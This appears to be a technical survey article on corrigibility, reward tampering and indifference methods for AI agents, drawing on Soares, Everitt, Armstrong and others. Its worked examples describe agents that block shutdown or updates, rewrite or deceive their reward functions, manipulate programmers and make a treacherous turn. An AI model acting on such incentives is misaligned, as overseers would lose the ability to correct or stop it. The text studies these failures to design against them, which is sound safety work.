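# Reward-function uncertainty and corrigibility in the design of AI agents

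## An agent whose reward function people may want to change

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, an agent is corrigible if it accepts correction or shutdown by the people responsible for it without obstructing them. Stronger definitions also require the agent to help. Corrigibility is difficult to achieve in agents that choose actions by their predicted consequences. Such an agent has a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each situation, and acts to make the expected total large. Designers seldom get this rule right at the first attempt, so they will eventually want to revise it, or to switch the agent off while they work out what went wrong. But revising the rule changes what the agent does afterwards, which can lower the expected total as measured by the original rule.

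Reward-function uncertainty is one proposed remedy. An agent that does not know which reward function is right can treat a correction as information about which one is right. Other remedies leave the agent certain of its reward function but remove its incentive to protect that function from change. All of these remedies start from the same formal model.

### States, actions and rewards

The usual model of a planning agent is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each time step, the world is in some state, the agent takes an action, and the world moves to a new state. A transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each next state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. The model is called "Markov" because these probabilities depend only on s and a, not on earlier states or actions. A reward function R(s) assigns a number to each state, and the agent's task is to maximize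 the expected sum of these numbers.

A policy is a rule that gives the action to take, or the probability of each action, after each history. Planning is the search for a good policy. The agent uses the transition function to work out where each candidate course of action could lead, adds up the rewards along the way, weighted by their probabilities, and chooses the course with the highest total. In reinforcement learning, the agent does not know the transitions or the rewards beforehand and has to learn about them from experience.

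Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use a small gridworld, a board of square cells, as their running example. The agent pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them, and part of the board is a goal area. In the simplest version the reward at time t is

R_t = (diamonds in the goal area) − (rocks in the goal area).

The agent receives this amount at every step, so a diamond earns more reward the sooner it arrives. One that arrives at step 5 of a 20-step episode and stays there adds 1 to the reward at each of 16 steps.

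So far the reward function has been a fixed part of the problem, like the rules of chess. In a real system, it is a program on a computer. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) point out in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* that the physical system that computes the reward is part of the world the agent acts in, and that the world can change it. "The reward" can therefore mean three things. The intended reward is what the designers want to reward. The implemented reward is what the installed reward function computes. The observed reward is the number the agent receives.

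The designers of a self-driving car want it to reach a certain address. The installed program reads the car's GPS receiver and returns 1 when the coordinates match. If a designer typed in the wrong address, the implemented reward differs from the intended one from the start, and the car follows its program correctly to the wrong street. In a hypothetical case from Everitt and colleagues, the address is right, but the car finds a bug in the receiver that lets it appear to have arrived, so it stops driving. The program is sound in this case, but its input is false. A car that could overwrite the program could also install a function that returns 1 everywhere.

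*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes behaviour that meets the letter of an objective but misses the intended outcome, as when a student copies someone else's homework. Everitt and colleagues use "reward tampering" more narrowly, for cases in which the agent interferes with the reward process itself. The agent may alter the reward function, the feedback that trains it, or the information that reaches it. Tampering is a separate problem from gaming, but it makes gaming much harder to correct. People usually discover a bad reward function by watching what the agent does with it, and then they fix it. An agent that tampers with the function or blocks the fix prevents them from doing so.

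### Why an agent may score higher if nobody can correct it

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) consider an agent that maximises the expected value of a utility function U, which here amounts to a reward function over whole histories. Suppose that the programmers intended a different function, U\*, and propose to install it. After the change, the agent's actions would serve U\*. But the agent evaluates the change beforehand, using U, and in most cases expected U is higher if the agent goes on maximising U. The agent will therefore usually prefer a plan in which the change never happens.

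Suppose an agent expects a total reward of 10 if it carries on undisturbed and 2 if people replace its reward function partway through, both measured by its current function. With an even chance of replacement, the expected total is 6. An action that makes replacement impossible but lowers the total by 1 yields 9. Because 9 is more than 6, the agent has a reason to take that action even if it has no survival instinct or hostility.

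Soares and colleagues point out that an agent may understand that its programmers wanted U\* and still have an incentive to stop them from installing it, since the switch would score poorly under U. The same reasoning applies to shutdown, the crudest form of correction, because the agent can score higher on almost any U by continuing to run. The agent can also have an incentive to deceive its programmers. In the worst case they consider, it behaves as a U\*-maximiser until it is powerful enough to avoid correction, and then begins to maximise U. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this a "treacherous turn".

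A reinforcement learner that maximises the reward it receives, by contrast, gives its present reward function no special weight, because it will collect whatever reward later functions assign. It therefore has reason to resist a correction that would make reward scarcer, and equally good reason to bring about a change that would make reward plentiful. The designers lose control of the function whether the agent guards it, as the first kind does, or rewrites it, as this kind may.

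Soares and colleagues argue against trying to fix these problems by penalizing the agent for deception, for blocking its off switch, or for building a successor without one. Such penalties leave the underlying incentive in place. An agent that gains by misleading its programmers, but is penalized for anything that fits the definition of deception, has reason to search for ways of misleading them that fall outside the definition. The search may fail, but the designers have still built a system that runs a search which harms them if it succeeds. They would do better to build an agent that gains nothing from such a search.

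The argument concerns which actions score well, but a given learning algorithm may not find them. DeepMind (2017) tested two standard learning agents of the time in a toy environment with an off switch. One of them, A2C, learned to press a button that disabled the switch, while the other, Rainbow DQN, walked directly to the goal. Although this was a single small environment, the results show that an agent can learn the obstructive behaviour and that the incentive alone does not determine whether it will.

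### What corrigibility requires

The 2015 paper gives four minimum requirements for a corrigible agent:

1. It must at least tolerate, and preferably assist, the programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It must not attempt to manipulate or deceive its programmers.
3. It should tend to repair safety measures, such as shutdown buttons, when they break, or at least tell the programmers about the breakage.
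4. It must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems. Any agent it creates must be corrigible too.

This is a demanding list. The third requirement asks for initiative: an agent that stands by while its off switch rusts through does not meet it. To get something they could analyse mathematically, Soares and colleagues turn to a much smaller problem, an agent with a shutdown button. The agent acts once, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, the agent observes which, and then it acts again. The programmers have a first attempt at their own goals, U_N, which they do not fully trust, and a second function, U_S, that rewards shutting down. They want to combine the two into a single function U, for which the paper lists five desiderata:

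1. U must give the agent an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. U must not give it an incentive to prevent the pressing of the button.
3. U must not give it an incentive to press the button itself, or to cause the pressing in some other way.
4. U must give it an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as these also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent should maximise U_N.

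The two lists overlap but differ. The shutdown list omits the repair of broken safety measures, and it adds a danger that the general list leaves implicit: an agent with too much to gain from shutdown will try to get itself shut down. If such an agent cannot reach the button, it might do something alarming so that the programmers press it. The fifth desideratum is easy to overlook, but it rules out the simplest solutions, such as an agent that does nothing, which would satisfy most of the others.

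Soares and colleagues knew of no function that met all five conditions. Much of the later work requires less than either list. Everitt and colleagues, for instance, look for agents that gain nothing by tampering with the reward process, which leaves open whether those agents would repair a broken shutdown button.

### Reading a causal influence diagram

To show that a design offers no such advantage, we can use a causal influence diagram to check what the agent can gain by influencing each variable. The diagram is a graph in which squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards, and circles for everything else. A solid arrow from one node to another means that the first may causally affect the second. A dotted arrow from a node to a decision means that the agent knows the node's value when it decides. The arrows never form a loop.

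*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) illustrates the method with a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online. The lecturer cares about the students' test results, which are affected by attendance. Attendance is affected by the lecturer's decision, illness among the students and the number of graduate students in the class. The lecturer has also recently read the reviews of a paper, which don't affect the test results.

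The lecturer's decision can serve to influence attendance. The lecturer would also gain from being able to control student illness, but no arrow runs from the decision to illness, so the decision cannot affect it. The decision cannot affect the paper reviews either, and controlling them would not help, because they cannot affect the tests.

The general rule concerns instrumental goals, which are things an agent brings about because they lead to more reward, and not because the reward function itself values them. An agent can have an instrumental goal to influence a variable X only if X lies on a directed path from a decision to a reward:

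decision → … → X → … → reward.

The first half of the path gives the agent the means to influence X, and the second half gives it a reason.

Carey and colleagues prove a precise version of this rule for diagrams with a single decision. *Agent Incentives* (2021) develops the idea under the name "instrumental control incentive". If the diagram has no such path through X, the agent has nothing to gain by way of X under any set of probabilities consistent with the diagram. If it does have one, the agent has something to gain under at least one such set, but not necessarily the actual one. A diagram can therefore rule out an instrumental goal but can't prove that the agent has one. For example, if students who skip the lecture read the textbook and do exactly as well on the test, the lecturer has no reason to influence attendance, even though it is still on the path.

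Even the negative verdict is reliable only if the diagram has the right arrows. Leaving out an arrow assumes that one thing does not directly affect another, which is sometimes a bold assumption. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and works out how to write an update of its own. A diagram without an arrow from the agent's actions to its updates would wrongly lead to a negative verdict for that agent.

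A second rule is that if every path from a variable to the reward runs through the agent's own later actions, the only instrumental goal the agent can have for that variable is to make it more informative. A doctor who orders a blood test is in roughly this position. The result affects the patient only through the treatment the doctor chooses, so the doctor benefits from an accurate test but not from a low reading in itself. If the hospital paid a bonus for low readings, there would be a path to the reward that bypassed the choice of treatment, and the rule would no longer apply.

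An MDP makes a simple diagram. Each state and action has an arrow to the next state, and each state has an arrow to its reward. To allow for a reward function that can change, Everitt and colleagues add a node Θ_t for the implemented function at time t and write the observed reward as R(S_t; Θ_t), where S_t is the state. The intended function is Θ\*. The implemented function at the next step depends on the present one, on the intended one (through the corrections people make), on the state, and on what the agent does. This last dependence adds a new kind of path. The agent's first action can now reach a later reward in two ways:

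- action → state → reward
- action → implemented reward function → reward

People benefit from the first path because they care about the state of the world, but they seldom get anything directly from the second. Both paths affect the same observed reward, however, and a standard agent will use whichever increases it more.

### Rocks and diamonds with a changeable reward function

The gridworld of Everitt and colleagues turns this diagram into a concrete case. The board now contains a user and two special tiles, one for each of two reward parameters. The reward at time t becomes

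R_t = Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area).

Each parameter is either +1 or −1. The intended task is to gather diamonds, but the initial function has the signs reversed, so it rewards rocks. If the agent visits the user's tile, the user corrects this by setting Θ_diamond to +1 and Θ_rock to −1. If the agent steps on a parameter tile, that parameter's sign flips.

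The formula gives the following rewards per time step:

| In the goal area | Initial function | After the user's correction | Both parameters at +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diamond | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| One rock | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Two rocks | +2 | −2 | +2 |
| One diamond and one rock | 0 | 0 | +2 |

With both parameters at +1, every object adds to the agent's reward, so the last column is never lower than the other two, whatever the goal area contains. An optimal standard agent therefore sets both parameters to +1 and collects both rocks and diamonds. Since Θ_rock starts at +1, the agent only needs to step on the diamond tile once and then avoid the user, whose correction would make rocks reduce its reward again. This gives the agent the highest observed reward the board allows, although each rock it delivers loses a point under the intended reward function.

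*Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* describes another version of the board, in which the agent can change its reward function by pushing a "reward-word". The board has more rocks than diamonds, and the agent earns the most reward by pushing the word and then gathering rocks, although the user wanted diamonds.

The agent is supposed to affect its reward function by visiting the user, so a definition of tampering has to separate that influence from the illegitimate kind. Everitt and colleagues specify conditions under which the designers expect the implemented function to come to match the intended one. On this board, the agent must not walk around the user or step on the parameter tiles. The agent tampers if it influences the function by causing such a condition to fail, so avoiding a correction counts as much as forging one. This definition depends on an interpretation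 that the bare MDP does not contain. Considered purely as a game, the board has two tiles that affect the score, and stepping on them is good play. The tiles are part of a reward function, and stepping on them is tampering, only because the designers meant them that way. The problem a standard agent solves does not include this distinction, so one should not expect the agent to respect it.

### Two broad strategies

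There are two main ways to take the implemented function off the path from action to reward. One is to hold the scoring function fixed. At time k the agent predicts future states and scores them all with Θ_k, its current function, even if that function will later change. Flipping a tile then adds nothing to the total directly, but it can still affect the total indirectly, because a changed function changes what the agent will do later and therefore which states occur. These designs need a further device to remove the agent's incentive to cause or prevent such changes. One candidate is an indifference method, which adjusts the reward so that the agent neither gains nor loses from a correction.

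The other strategy treats the right reward function as an unknown fact. In the diagram, a hidden node feeds into the rewards, and no path leads to it from anything the agent does, so the agent can learn about the function, including from corrections, but cannot change it. Everitt and colleagues consider both strategies useful but see drawbacks in each. An agent that evaluates plans with its present reward function may adopt one plan today and undo it tomorrow, when the function has changed. A hidden reward function is harder to specify and takes more computation to optimise. Soares and colleagues had a more basic worry about the second strategy. The programmers must still specify how the agent works out the right function from what it observes, and if they get that rule wrong, an agent that is uncertain about its rewards may resist correction of the rule.

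## Agents that plan with the reward function they have now

Holding the scoring function fixed changes one index in the sum that the agent tries to make large. At time k, a standard agent scores each predicted state with the function that will be in place by then:

R(S_{k+1}; Θ_{k+1}) + R(S_{k+2}; Θ_{k+2}) + … + R(S_m; Θ_m),

where m is the last step of the episode. A current-reward agent uses Θ_k, the function it has now, throughout:

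R(S_{k+1}; Θ_k) + R(S_{k+2}; Θ_k) + … + R(S_m; Θ_k).

When a current-reward agent on the rocks-and-diamonds board considers stepping on the diamond tile, it still counts each diamond it would later deliver as −1, because that is a diamond's value in Θ_k. The agent can't change this value by rewriting Θ_k, because Θ_k is already set when the agent chooses its action at time k.

The method requires a model that predicts states and a reward function that the agent can apply to those predictions, so an agent that only receives reward values from outside cannot use it. Everitt and colleagues (2019) note that the method is easiest to implement when the agent knows the parameters of its reward function.

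### Early versions of the design

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for rewrites. Before it makes a rewrite, it must find a formal proof that doing so yields higher utility than leaving the code alone and continuing to search. The program measures utility with the function it has at the time, so it can replace that function only if the replacement is provably better by the old function's standard.

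Daniel Dewey proposed a related design in 2011, the "observation-utility maximiser", which applies a utility function to its history of actions and observations instead of maximising a reward signal. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) contrast it with a reinforcement learner, which works against whatever designers try in order to keep it from seizing control of its reward. They argue that Dewey's design avoids this problem, but that it remains difficult to specify how such an agent should learn its utility function without creating other problems.

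Orseau and Ring also studied self-modifying agents in 2011. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, later put several such designs into one formal model. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and the utility function it will use from the next step on. They compare three agents, using the example of a chess player that submits its moves as text. A bug in the text interface lets the agent type a certain command to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the maximum.

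The "hedonistic" agent scores each future step with the function it will have by then. For this agent, typing the command is optimal whatever happens on the board, because it secures the highest possible total, 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor by which the agent multiplies the value of each successive step. When γ is 0.9, the total is 10.

The "realistic" agent evaluates the future with its present utility function and correctly predicts how changing that function would change its play. It predicts that if the function gave every position maximum utility, it would no longer have a reason to win, so it doesn't change the function. The "ignorant" agent also evaluates the future with its present function, but it predicts the future as if it would keep following its present policy. It therefore expects the same total utility whether or not it types the command.

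Everitt, Filan and colleagues judge each agent by its initial utility function, which they assume captures what the designers want. By that standard, only the realistic agent succeeds. But they acknowledge that if the initial function is wrong, this agent will resist correction, as Soares and colleagues feared. If the designers planned for the utility function to change as the agent learns more, a realistic agent will also have an incentive to modify itself so that it stops learning.

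### Whether the agent foresees its own change

A current-reward agent might push rocks into the goal area for several steps, receive a correction, and then push them out again to make room for diamonds. A designer has to decide whether the agent should account for this time inconsistency (TI) when planning.

Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that a sufficiently intelligent system will, and that it will therefore preserve its goals, since future versions that share a goal are more likely to achieve it. In a causal influence diagram, his argument corresponds to this path:

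action → next reward function → next action → later state → reward, by the present function.

Scoring with Θ_k leaves this indirect path in place, and an agent that takes the path into account when planning is TI-considering. It plans backwards from the last step. For each state and each reward function it might have at that step, it finds the action that scores highest under that function. It then finds the best action at the step before, given what its later self will do, and repeats this until it reaches the present.

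A TI-ignoring agent never has to predict its future reward functions. It looks for the policy that scores best by its current reward function, as if that policy would govern every later step. At the next step, it plans again with whatever reward function it has by then. This is like planning with an altered model of the world in which the correction never comes.

Suppose a task has ten steps, each worth 1 under the agent's current reward function. After step 1, the designers will install an update, and the agent will then spend the remaining steps on things worth 0 under the current function. The agent can block the update, but blocking it uses up step 1. For the standard agent, which is also in the table, we assume the new function will give 2 per step.

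| Agent | Total if it allows the update | Total if it blocks the update | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI-considering | 1 + 9 × 0 = 1 | 0 + 9 × 1 = 9 | Blocks |
| TI-ignoring | 10 × 1 = 10 (imagined) | 0 + 9 × 1 = 9 | Allows |
| Standard | 1 + 9 × 2 = 19 | 0 + 9 × 1 = 9 | Allows |

The TI-ignoring agent allows the update because it compares 9 with a total it will never get. By its original function, it ends up with 1. As Everitt, Filan and colleagues point out, such an agent could have a model that correctly predicts the effects of self-modification and still choose its actions by a calculation that leaves them out. The standard agent also allows the update, but only because the new function happens to give high rewards. If it gave 0.5 per step, allowing the update would yield 5.5, and the standard agent would block it.

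Everitt and colleagues (2021) work out what an optimal agent of each kind would do on the board with the user and the two parameter tiles. The initial function rewards rocks. The agent starts directly above the user's tile, with a wall on its right, so the shortest routes to the rocks run over the user. The TI-considering agent goes around the user, which takes two extra moves, and also avoids the parameter tiles. It then gathers rocks for the rest of the episode. The TI-ignoring agent has no reason to take the detour. It walks over the user, receives the correction, and gathers diamonds as intended.

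This good result depends partly on the layout, because the TI-ignoring agent doesn't seek correction. If the designers had put the user in a far corner, the agent would have gone straight to the rocks and never been corrected.

### What the designs assume

Everitt and colleagues state two results for current-reward agents. If the reward functions are private, uninformative and state-based, the only instrumental goal a TI-considering agent may have for its implemented reward function is to preserve it (Claim 2). "Preserve" here means that the later function must lead to actions that are also best under the present one, so a rewrite that doubled every reward would be acceptable. If the reward functions are private and state-based, a TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence the implemented function (Claim 3).

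A reward function is private if it affects the world only through the agent's actions. It is not private if other parties can read it. Everitt and colleagues suggest that an agent might then change its function to convince others that it is inclined to cooperate. For example, suppliers might inspect a purchasing agent's code and offer lower prices to buyers with a built-in penalty for breaking contracts. Both kinds of agent may have a reason to install the penalty, because lower prices would increase reward under the agent's current function. The TI-ignoring agent may find the penalty more attractive than the TI-considering agent does, because it plans as if it would get the lower prices and remain as free to break contracts as before.

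A reward function is uninformative if knowing it does not help to predict the next state, once the agent knows the present state and its own action:

P(S_{t+1} | S_t, A_t, Θ_1, …, Θ_t) = P(S_{t+1} | S_t, A_t).

This assumption fails if people's edits reveal facts about the world. For example, the user of a delivery robot may know which roads have flooded and adjust the rewards accordingly. A TI-considering agent could then gain by tampering with its reward function just to see how the user reacts. The TI-ignoring agent has no use for this information because it plans as if it would never observe its later reward functions. Claim 3 therefore holds without the assumption.

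A reward function is state-based if the reward for a state depends only on that state, and not on the agent's reward function at the time. A designer could try to discourage self-modification by penalising every change to the function, but the reward would then no longer be state-based. Everitt, Filan and colleagues consider such a penalty and reject it as unnecessary. It would also forbid useful changes, such as a rewrite that makes the agent's computations faster. When people want to correct the agent, the penalty can give it a reason to resist. Suppose that in the ten-step task the agent loses 0.2 reward for every step on which its function differs from the original. With this penalty, the TI-ignoring agent expects 10 − 9 × 0.2 = 8.2 if it allows the update and 9 if it blocks it, so it blocks the update.

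Everitt and colleagues concede that these assumptions will not fully hold in many settings. Designers would have to judge case by case how far the assumptions are from being true and how much that matters.

### Ties and accidents

Even when its assumptions hold, Claim 3 does not guarantee that a TI-ignoring agent will allow an update. In the ten-step task, the agent allowed the update because blocking it would have used up a step. If blocking took no steps, the agent would expect a reward of 10 either way, so allowing the update and blocking it would both be optimal.

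Everitt, Filan and colleagues prove that, for their ignorant agent, any two policies have the same value if they differ only in that one modifies the agent at some point. Earlier, in *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) had argued that agents able to modify their utility functions would choose not to, under certain assumptions. Everitt, Filan and colleagues read his result as showing that at least one optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified. This is true even of the ignorant agent, but the result offers little protection if other optimal policies do modify the agent.

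What the agent does then depends on how it breaks ties. The main version of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine rewrites its code only if the rewrite's utility is provably greater than that of leaving the code alone, so it makes no change when the two are equal. Replacing ">" with "≥" in this condition gives a relaxed version, which goes ahead if the rewrite's utility is provably at least as great. A designer could tell a TI-ignoring agent to leave the update channel alone whenever two plans tie. But an agent that estimates values from data will seldom find an exact tie, and a small error in either direction is enough to determine which plan it chooses.

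A tie-breaking rule also doesn't help if the agent has an unrelated reason to prefer the harmful plan. Suppose the cable that carries updates runs across a shortcut, and the agent would sever the cable by driving over it. If the shortcut raises the expected total from 10 to 10.1, the TI-ignoring agent takes the shortcut. It gives the cable no weight in its calculation, so it will cut the cable without trying to escape correction. For the same reason, it wouldn't spend a step repairing the cable, so it fails to meet Soares and colleagues' requirement that a corrigible agent preserve people's ability to correct it. Everitt, Filan and colleagues list self-damage as the main risk of the TI-ignoring agent. It might, for example, wreck its own circuitry because it doesn't count the effect on its future actions.

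The TI-considering agent, by contrast, will protect its reward function from accidents, bugs and intruders, but also from its designers. Everitt and colleagues say that the choice between the two agents depends on whether it matters more that the agent guards its function or that the user can change it. When the designers aren't confident that they got the function right the first time, I think the user's ability to change it matters much more. Designers may also not make this choice deliberately, since some common learning algorithms, such as Q-learning and variants of Sarsa, may tend toward one kind of agent or the other by default.

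### A picture over the camera

Neither kind of agent has a reason to replace its reward function with a more generous one, but both may still have a reason to feed false information to their current function. Everitt, Filan and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their chess example. The realistic agent will not change its utility function to "return 1", but their result doesn't rule out that it will alter the chessboard program to report wins.

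In most real settings, the reward function receives an observation, such as a camera image, rather than the state of the world itself. The designers assume that the observation is related in a certain way to the things they care about. Some variation in that relation is acceptable, since the image also changes when the robot turns its head. The agent tampers with the input if it pushes the relation outside the range the designers intended, for example by holding a picture of a diamond in front of the lens. Everitt and colleagues call this RF-input tampering, where RF stands for reward function.

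Another version of the gridworld illustrates the problem. The agent sees only four tiles at a time, and its reward is the number of diamonds in its latest observation of the goal area. The board has one real diamond and a special tile that adds a fake diamond to the agent's view, like a small picture taped to the lens, which stays in place as the agent moves. To get the highest reward, the agent keeps stepping on this tile until fake diamonds fill its view, then walks to the goal area. Scoring with Θ_k does not prevent this, because the function hasn't changed since the start and correctly counts the diamonds in the image.

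Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, had studied the problem in a more abstract form. They imagine a "delusion box", a device between the agent and the world that the agent can program to replace any observation with another. A reinforcement learner can program the box to deliver the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Let P be the probability the agent assigns to the existence of the box, and let r be the average reward it expects without using it. By their argument, the value of using the box is greater than P, while the value of not using it is less than P·r + (1 − P). The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, once

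P > 1/(2 − r).

If r is 0.5, the agent needs to be only two-thirds sure that the box exists.

One of Ring and Orseau's other agents is closer to a current-reward agent. It has a fixed goal, defined as a function of its observations, and receives no reward signal that it could inflate. It also uses the box, because it can program the box to produce the shortest sequence of observations that satisfies the goal. Ring and Orseau remark that the Gödel machine would not prevent the use of the box either. They present these claims as "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems, and Hibbard notes that the arguments are not complete proofs. But the basic point doesn't depend on the details, because a fixed function of the observations gives the agent a reason to produce high-scoring observations by whatever means.

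If an agent shares a camera with its reward function, it has some reason not to cover the lens, because doing so would also blind the agent, which may need to see in order to act. Everitt and colleagues point out that this deterrent disappears if the two have separate sensors. In *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, Yampolskiy surveyed the wider literature on agents that take control of their own reward. Writing in 2013, he concluded that the problem remained unsolved for self-improving optimisers above a certain level of capability, although many people thought otherwise.

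### Rewarding what the agent believes

One remedy is to give the reward function the agent's whole history of actions and observations, so that the reward can depend on whether the agent stepped on the tile that adds fake diamonds. Everitt and colleagues observe that if some fixed policy reliably performs the task, there is a history-based reward function that rewards only following that policy, so the agent gains nothing by tampering. On the small board, this function would reward the agent for taking one step up and one step right, and then stopping. As they admit, this is of little practical use, because anyone who knew the right policy in that much detail could simply program it.

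Hibbard's proposal is more promising. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its history, then uses the reward function to score the state of affairs the model describes. Hibbard gives his dogs as an example. He can't see or hear them, but he is confident that they are resting in the kitchen, and he counts them as reasonably happy. He bases this judgement on his mental model and uses his observations only to keep that model up to date. Watching a film about happy dogs would therefore not change his beliefs about his own dogs.

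In his formal version, the agent considers programs q that might have generated its history h. It adopts the program with the highest value of P(h | q)·ρ(q), where ρ(q) is the program's prior probability. If the reward depends on a single yes-or-no fact s, it is

u(h) = P(s true | h)·u(s true) + P(s false | h)·u(s false).

Suppose s is "there is a diamond in the goal area", with a reward of 1 if s is true and 0 if it is false. An agent tapes a picture of a diamond over its camera lens and remembers doing so. The camera now shows a diamond, but the agent's belief that there is one in the goal area stays at, say, 0.02. A reward function based on the camera image gives 1, whereas one based on the agent's belief gives 0.02. Under the belief-based function, the agent would do better to leave the lens clear and fetch a diamond.

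The difficulty moves to linking the reward function to the model. The designers have to write the function before the agent learns its model, so they can't know how the model will represent a diamond. Hibbard suggests that they supply specifications, such as descriptions or images, for the agent to match to structures in the model. He concedes that the specifications may fail to match anything. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) names a related drawback of agents whose utility depends on the state of the environment: someone has to specify the utility function by hand. Hibbard supports his method with two simple examples and says he has no proof for a broad class of agents.

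Everitt and colleagues give conditions under which this approach would work. The reward function must correctly determine from the agent's beliefs whether the agent has completed the task. Otherwise, the agent may gain by entering belief states that the function evaluates incorrectly. The observations must also reveal progress on the task at least some of the time, or the beliefs will contain no information about it. The gridworld meets the second condition because the agent's view is clear at the start and adding a fifth fake diamond removes all the fakes. An agent trained to predict its observations therefore has reason to keep track of where the real diamond is.

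Belief-based rewards can also give an agent a reason to protect its predictive model. Suppose one predictive model represents 90 per cent confidence that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2 as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained model represents the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the old model would then encourage the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world has changed. A TI-considering agent foresees this and may resist retraining to preserve its predictive model. A TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal of preserving its model, provided that its reward function is fixed and its predictive model is private. But because it gives no weight to changes in its model, it also has no reason to prevent accidental damage to it.

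## Indifference methods: removing the gain or loss from being corrected

A TI-considering agent resists correction because it foresees that correction will lower its total reward. An indifference method keeps this foresight but adjusts the total so that the agent expects the same amount whether or not it is corrected. In the ten-step task, the TI-considering agent expected 1 if it allowed the update and 9 if it used a step to block it. If its reward function also added 9 at the moment of the update, allowing the update would yield 10, and the agent would no longer gain by using a step to block it. It is difficult to set this added reward correctly without giving the agent new reasons to misbehave.

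### A detonator and a random event

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the first hint that it is turning against people. An AI that plans ahead can defeat this precaution by first taking control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. But if the AI valued being blown up exactly as much as defecting successfully, seizing the explosives would gain it nothing and would add a step that could go wrong. If it defected at all, it would probably leave the explosives alone.

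Designers who knew how much the AI valued defection could simply lower that value. Armstrong's method is for designers who can read and edit the AI's utility function u but cannot understand it. They choose a chance event X that comes out as 1 or 0, where 1 sets off the explosives and is much the likelier outcome. They then group together all possible worlds that share the same history up to X. In each group E, call the worlds with X = 1 E₁ and the worlds with X = 0 E₀, and let U(E₁) and U(E₀) be their average utilities, weighted by probability. The new utility function is

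v = u, if X = 0;

v = u − U(E₁) + U(E₀), if X = 1.

If the worlds with an explosion have an average utility of 2 and the others an average of 10, the method adds 8 to the utility of every explosion world. Adding the same amount to each leaves the AI's ranking of those worlds unchanged. The two averages are now equal, so the AI gains nothing by making the explosion more or less likely.

Armstrong recommends something like a quantum measurement for X, so that its probability stays constant. This also prevents the AI from finding out beforehand that X = 0 is impossible. If it found that out, the worlds where X = 0 would have zero probability, and computing their average utility would mean dividing zero by zero.

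The method's drawback is that the AI evaluates every plan as if X = 0 were certain, because the shift gives the X = 1 worlds the average value of the X = 0 worlds. Suppose the explosives fail only once in a million times. The AI would still accept a bet that pays it $10 if they fail and costs it $1,000 if they go off, although it will almost certainly lose. Soares and colleagues also criticize this version for leading agents to take bad gambles, as if they held incorrect beliefs.

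Armstrong was also unsure whether the indifference would survive if the AI redesigned itself. He expected an AI to replace one indifferent utility function with another unless it had an outside reason not to, such as a rival who could see its utility function and threatened to blow up any AI with an indifferent one.

### The shutdown button

In the shutdown problem of Soares and colleagues, the event is the programmers' decision to press the button, which the agent can influence. The simplest combined function equals U_N if they don't press it and U_S if they do. The 2015 paper proves that if U_S assigns a fixed value c to shutting down, the agent has reason to prevent the press when c is too low and to cause it when c is too high.

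For example, say that normal operation is worth 10 and that the chance of a press is one half. At a cost of 1 to its normal operation, the agent can manipulate the programmers so that the chance falls to 10 per cent or rises to 90 per cent. Its expected totals are:

- no manipulation: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × c = 5 + 0.5c
- preventing the press: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × c = 8.1 + 0.1c
- provoking the press: 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × c = 0.9 + 0.9c

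The agent avoids manipulating the programmers only if c is between 7.75 and 10.25. If manipulation lowers the agent's utility by just 0.1, this range shrinks to between 9.775 and 10.025. The smaller this loss, the closer c must be to 10, the value of normal operation.

The programmers may not know that value when they build the agent, and it can change later. An agent that starts out indifferent and then wins the lottery has more to lose from a shutdown than it had before. Soares and colleagues therefore replace the fixed payment with a correction term f(a), which depends on the agent's first action a:

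U = U_N, if nobody presses the button;

U = U_S + f(a), if somebody presses it;

f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a].

E[U_N | no press; a] is the expected value of U_N if the agent takes action a and nobody presses the button. This first term of f compensates the agent for what it loses if someone presses the button. The second term subtracts what the agent expects to gain from U_S.

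To see what the agent maximises, take the expected value of U over the two cases:

E[U; a] = P(no press; a) × E[U_N | no press; a] + P(press; a) × (E[U_S | press; a] + f(a)).

Substituting the definition of f into the last bracket cancels the two U_S terms and leaves E[U_N | no press; a]. Both cases then have the same value, the probabilities add up to 1, and

E[U; a] = E[U_N | no press; a].

The agent chooses its first action as a U_N-maximiser would if it were sure that nobody would press the button. It will not accept any loss in expected U_N, conditional on no press, to change the chance of a press. If somebody presses the button, it shuts down, because f depends only on the first action and so cannot affect the choice of the second. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* stresses that the paper's results follow directly from maximising expected utility and need no unusual ideas about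 agents.

### What the agent neglects

The value of the first action no longer depends on U_S, so the agent does nothing to prepare for a shutdown. Soares and colleagues describe an agent about to write the control software for heavy machinery on a building site. It can write software that safely stops the machines when somebody presses the button, or slightly more convenient software that ignores the button. The following values are invented for illustration.

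| Software | U_N if no press | U_S if pressed | Correction f | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops on command | 99.9 | 0 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
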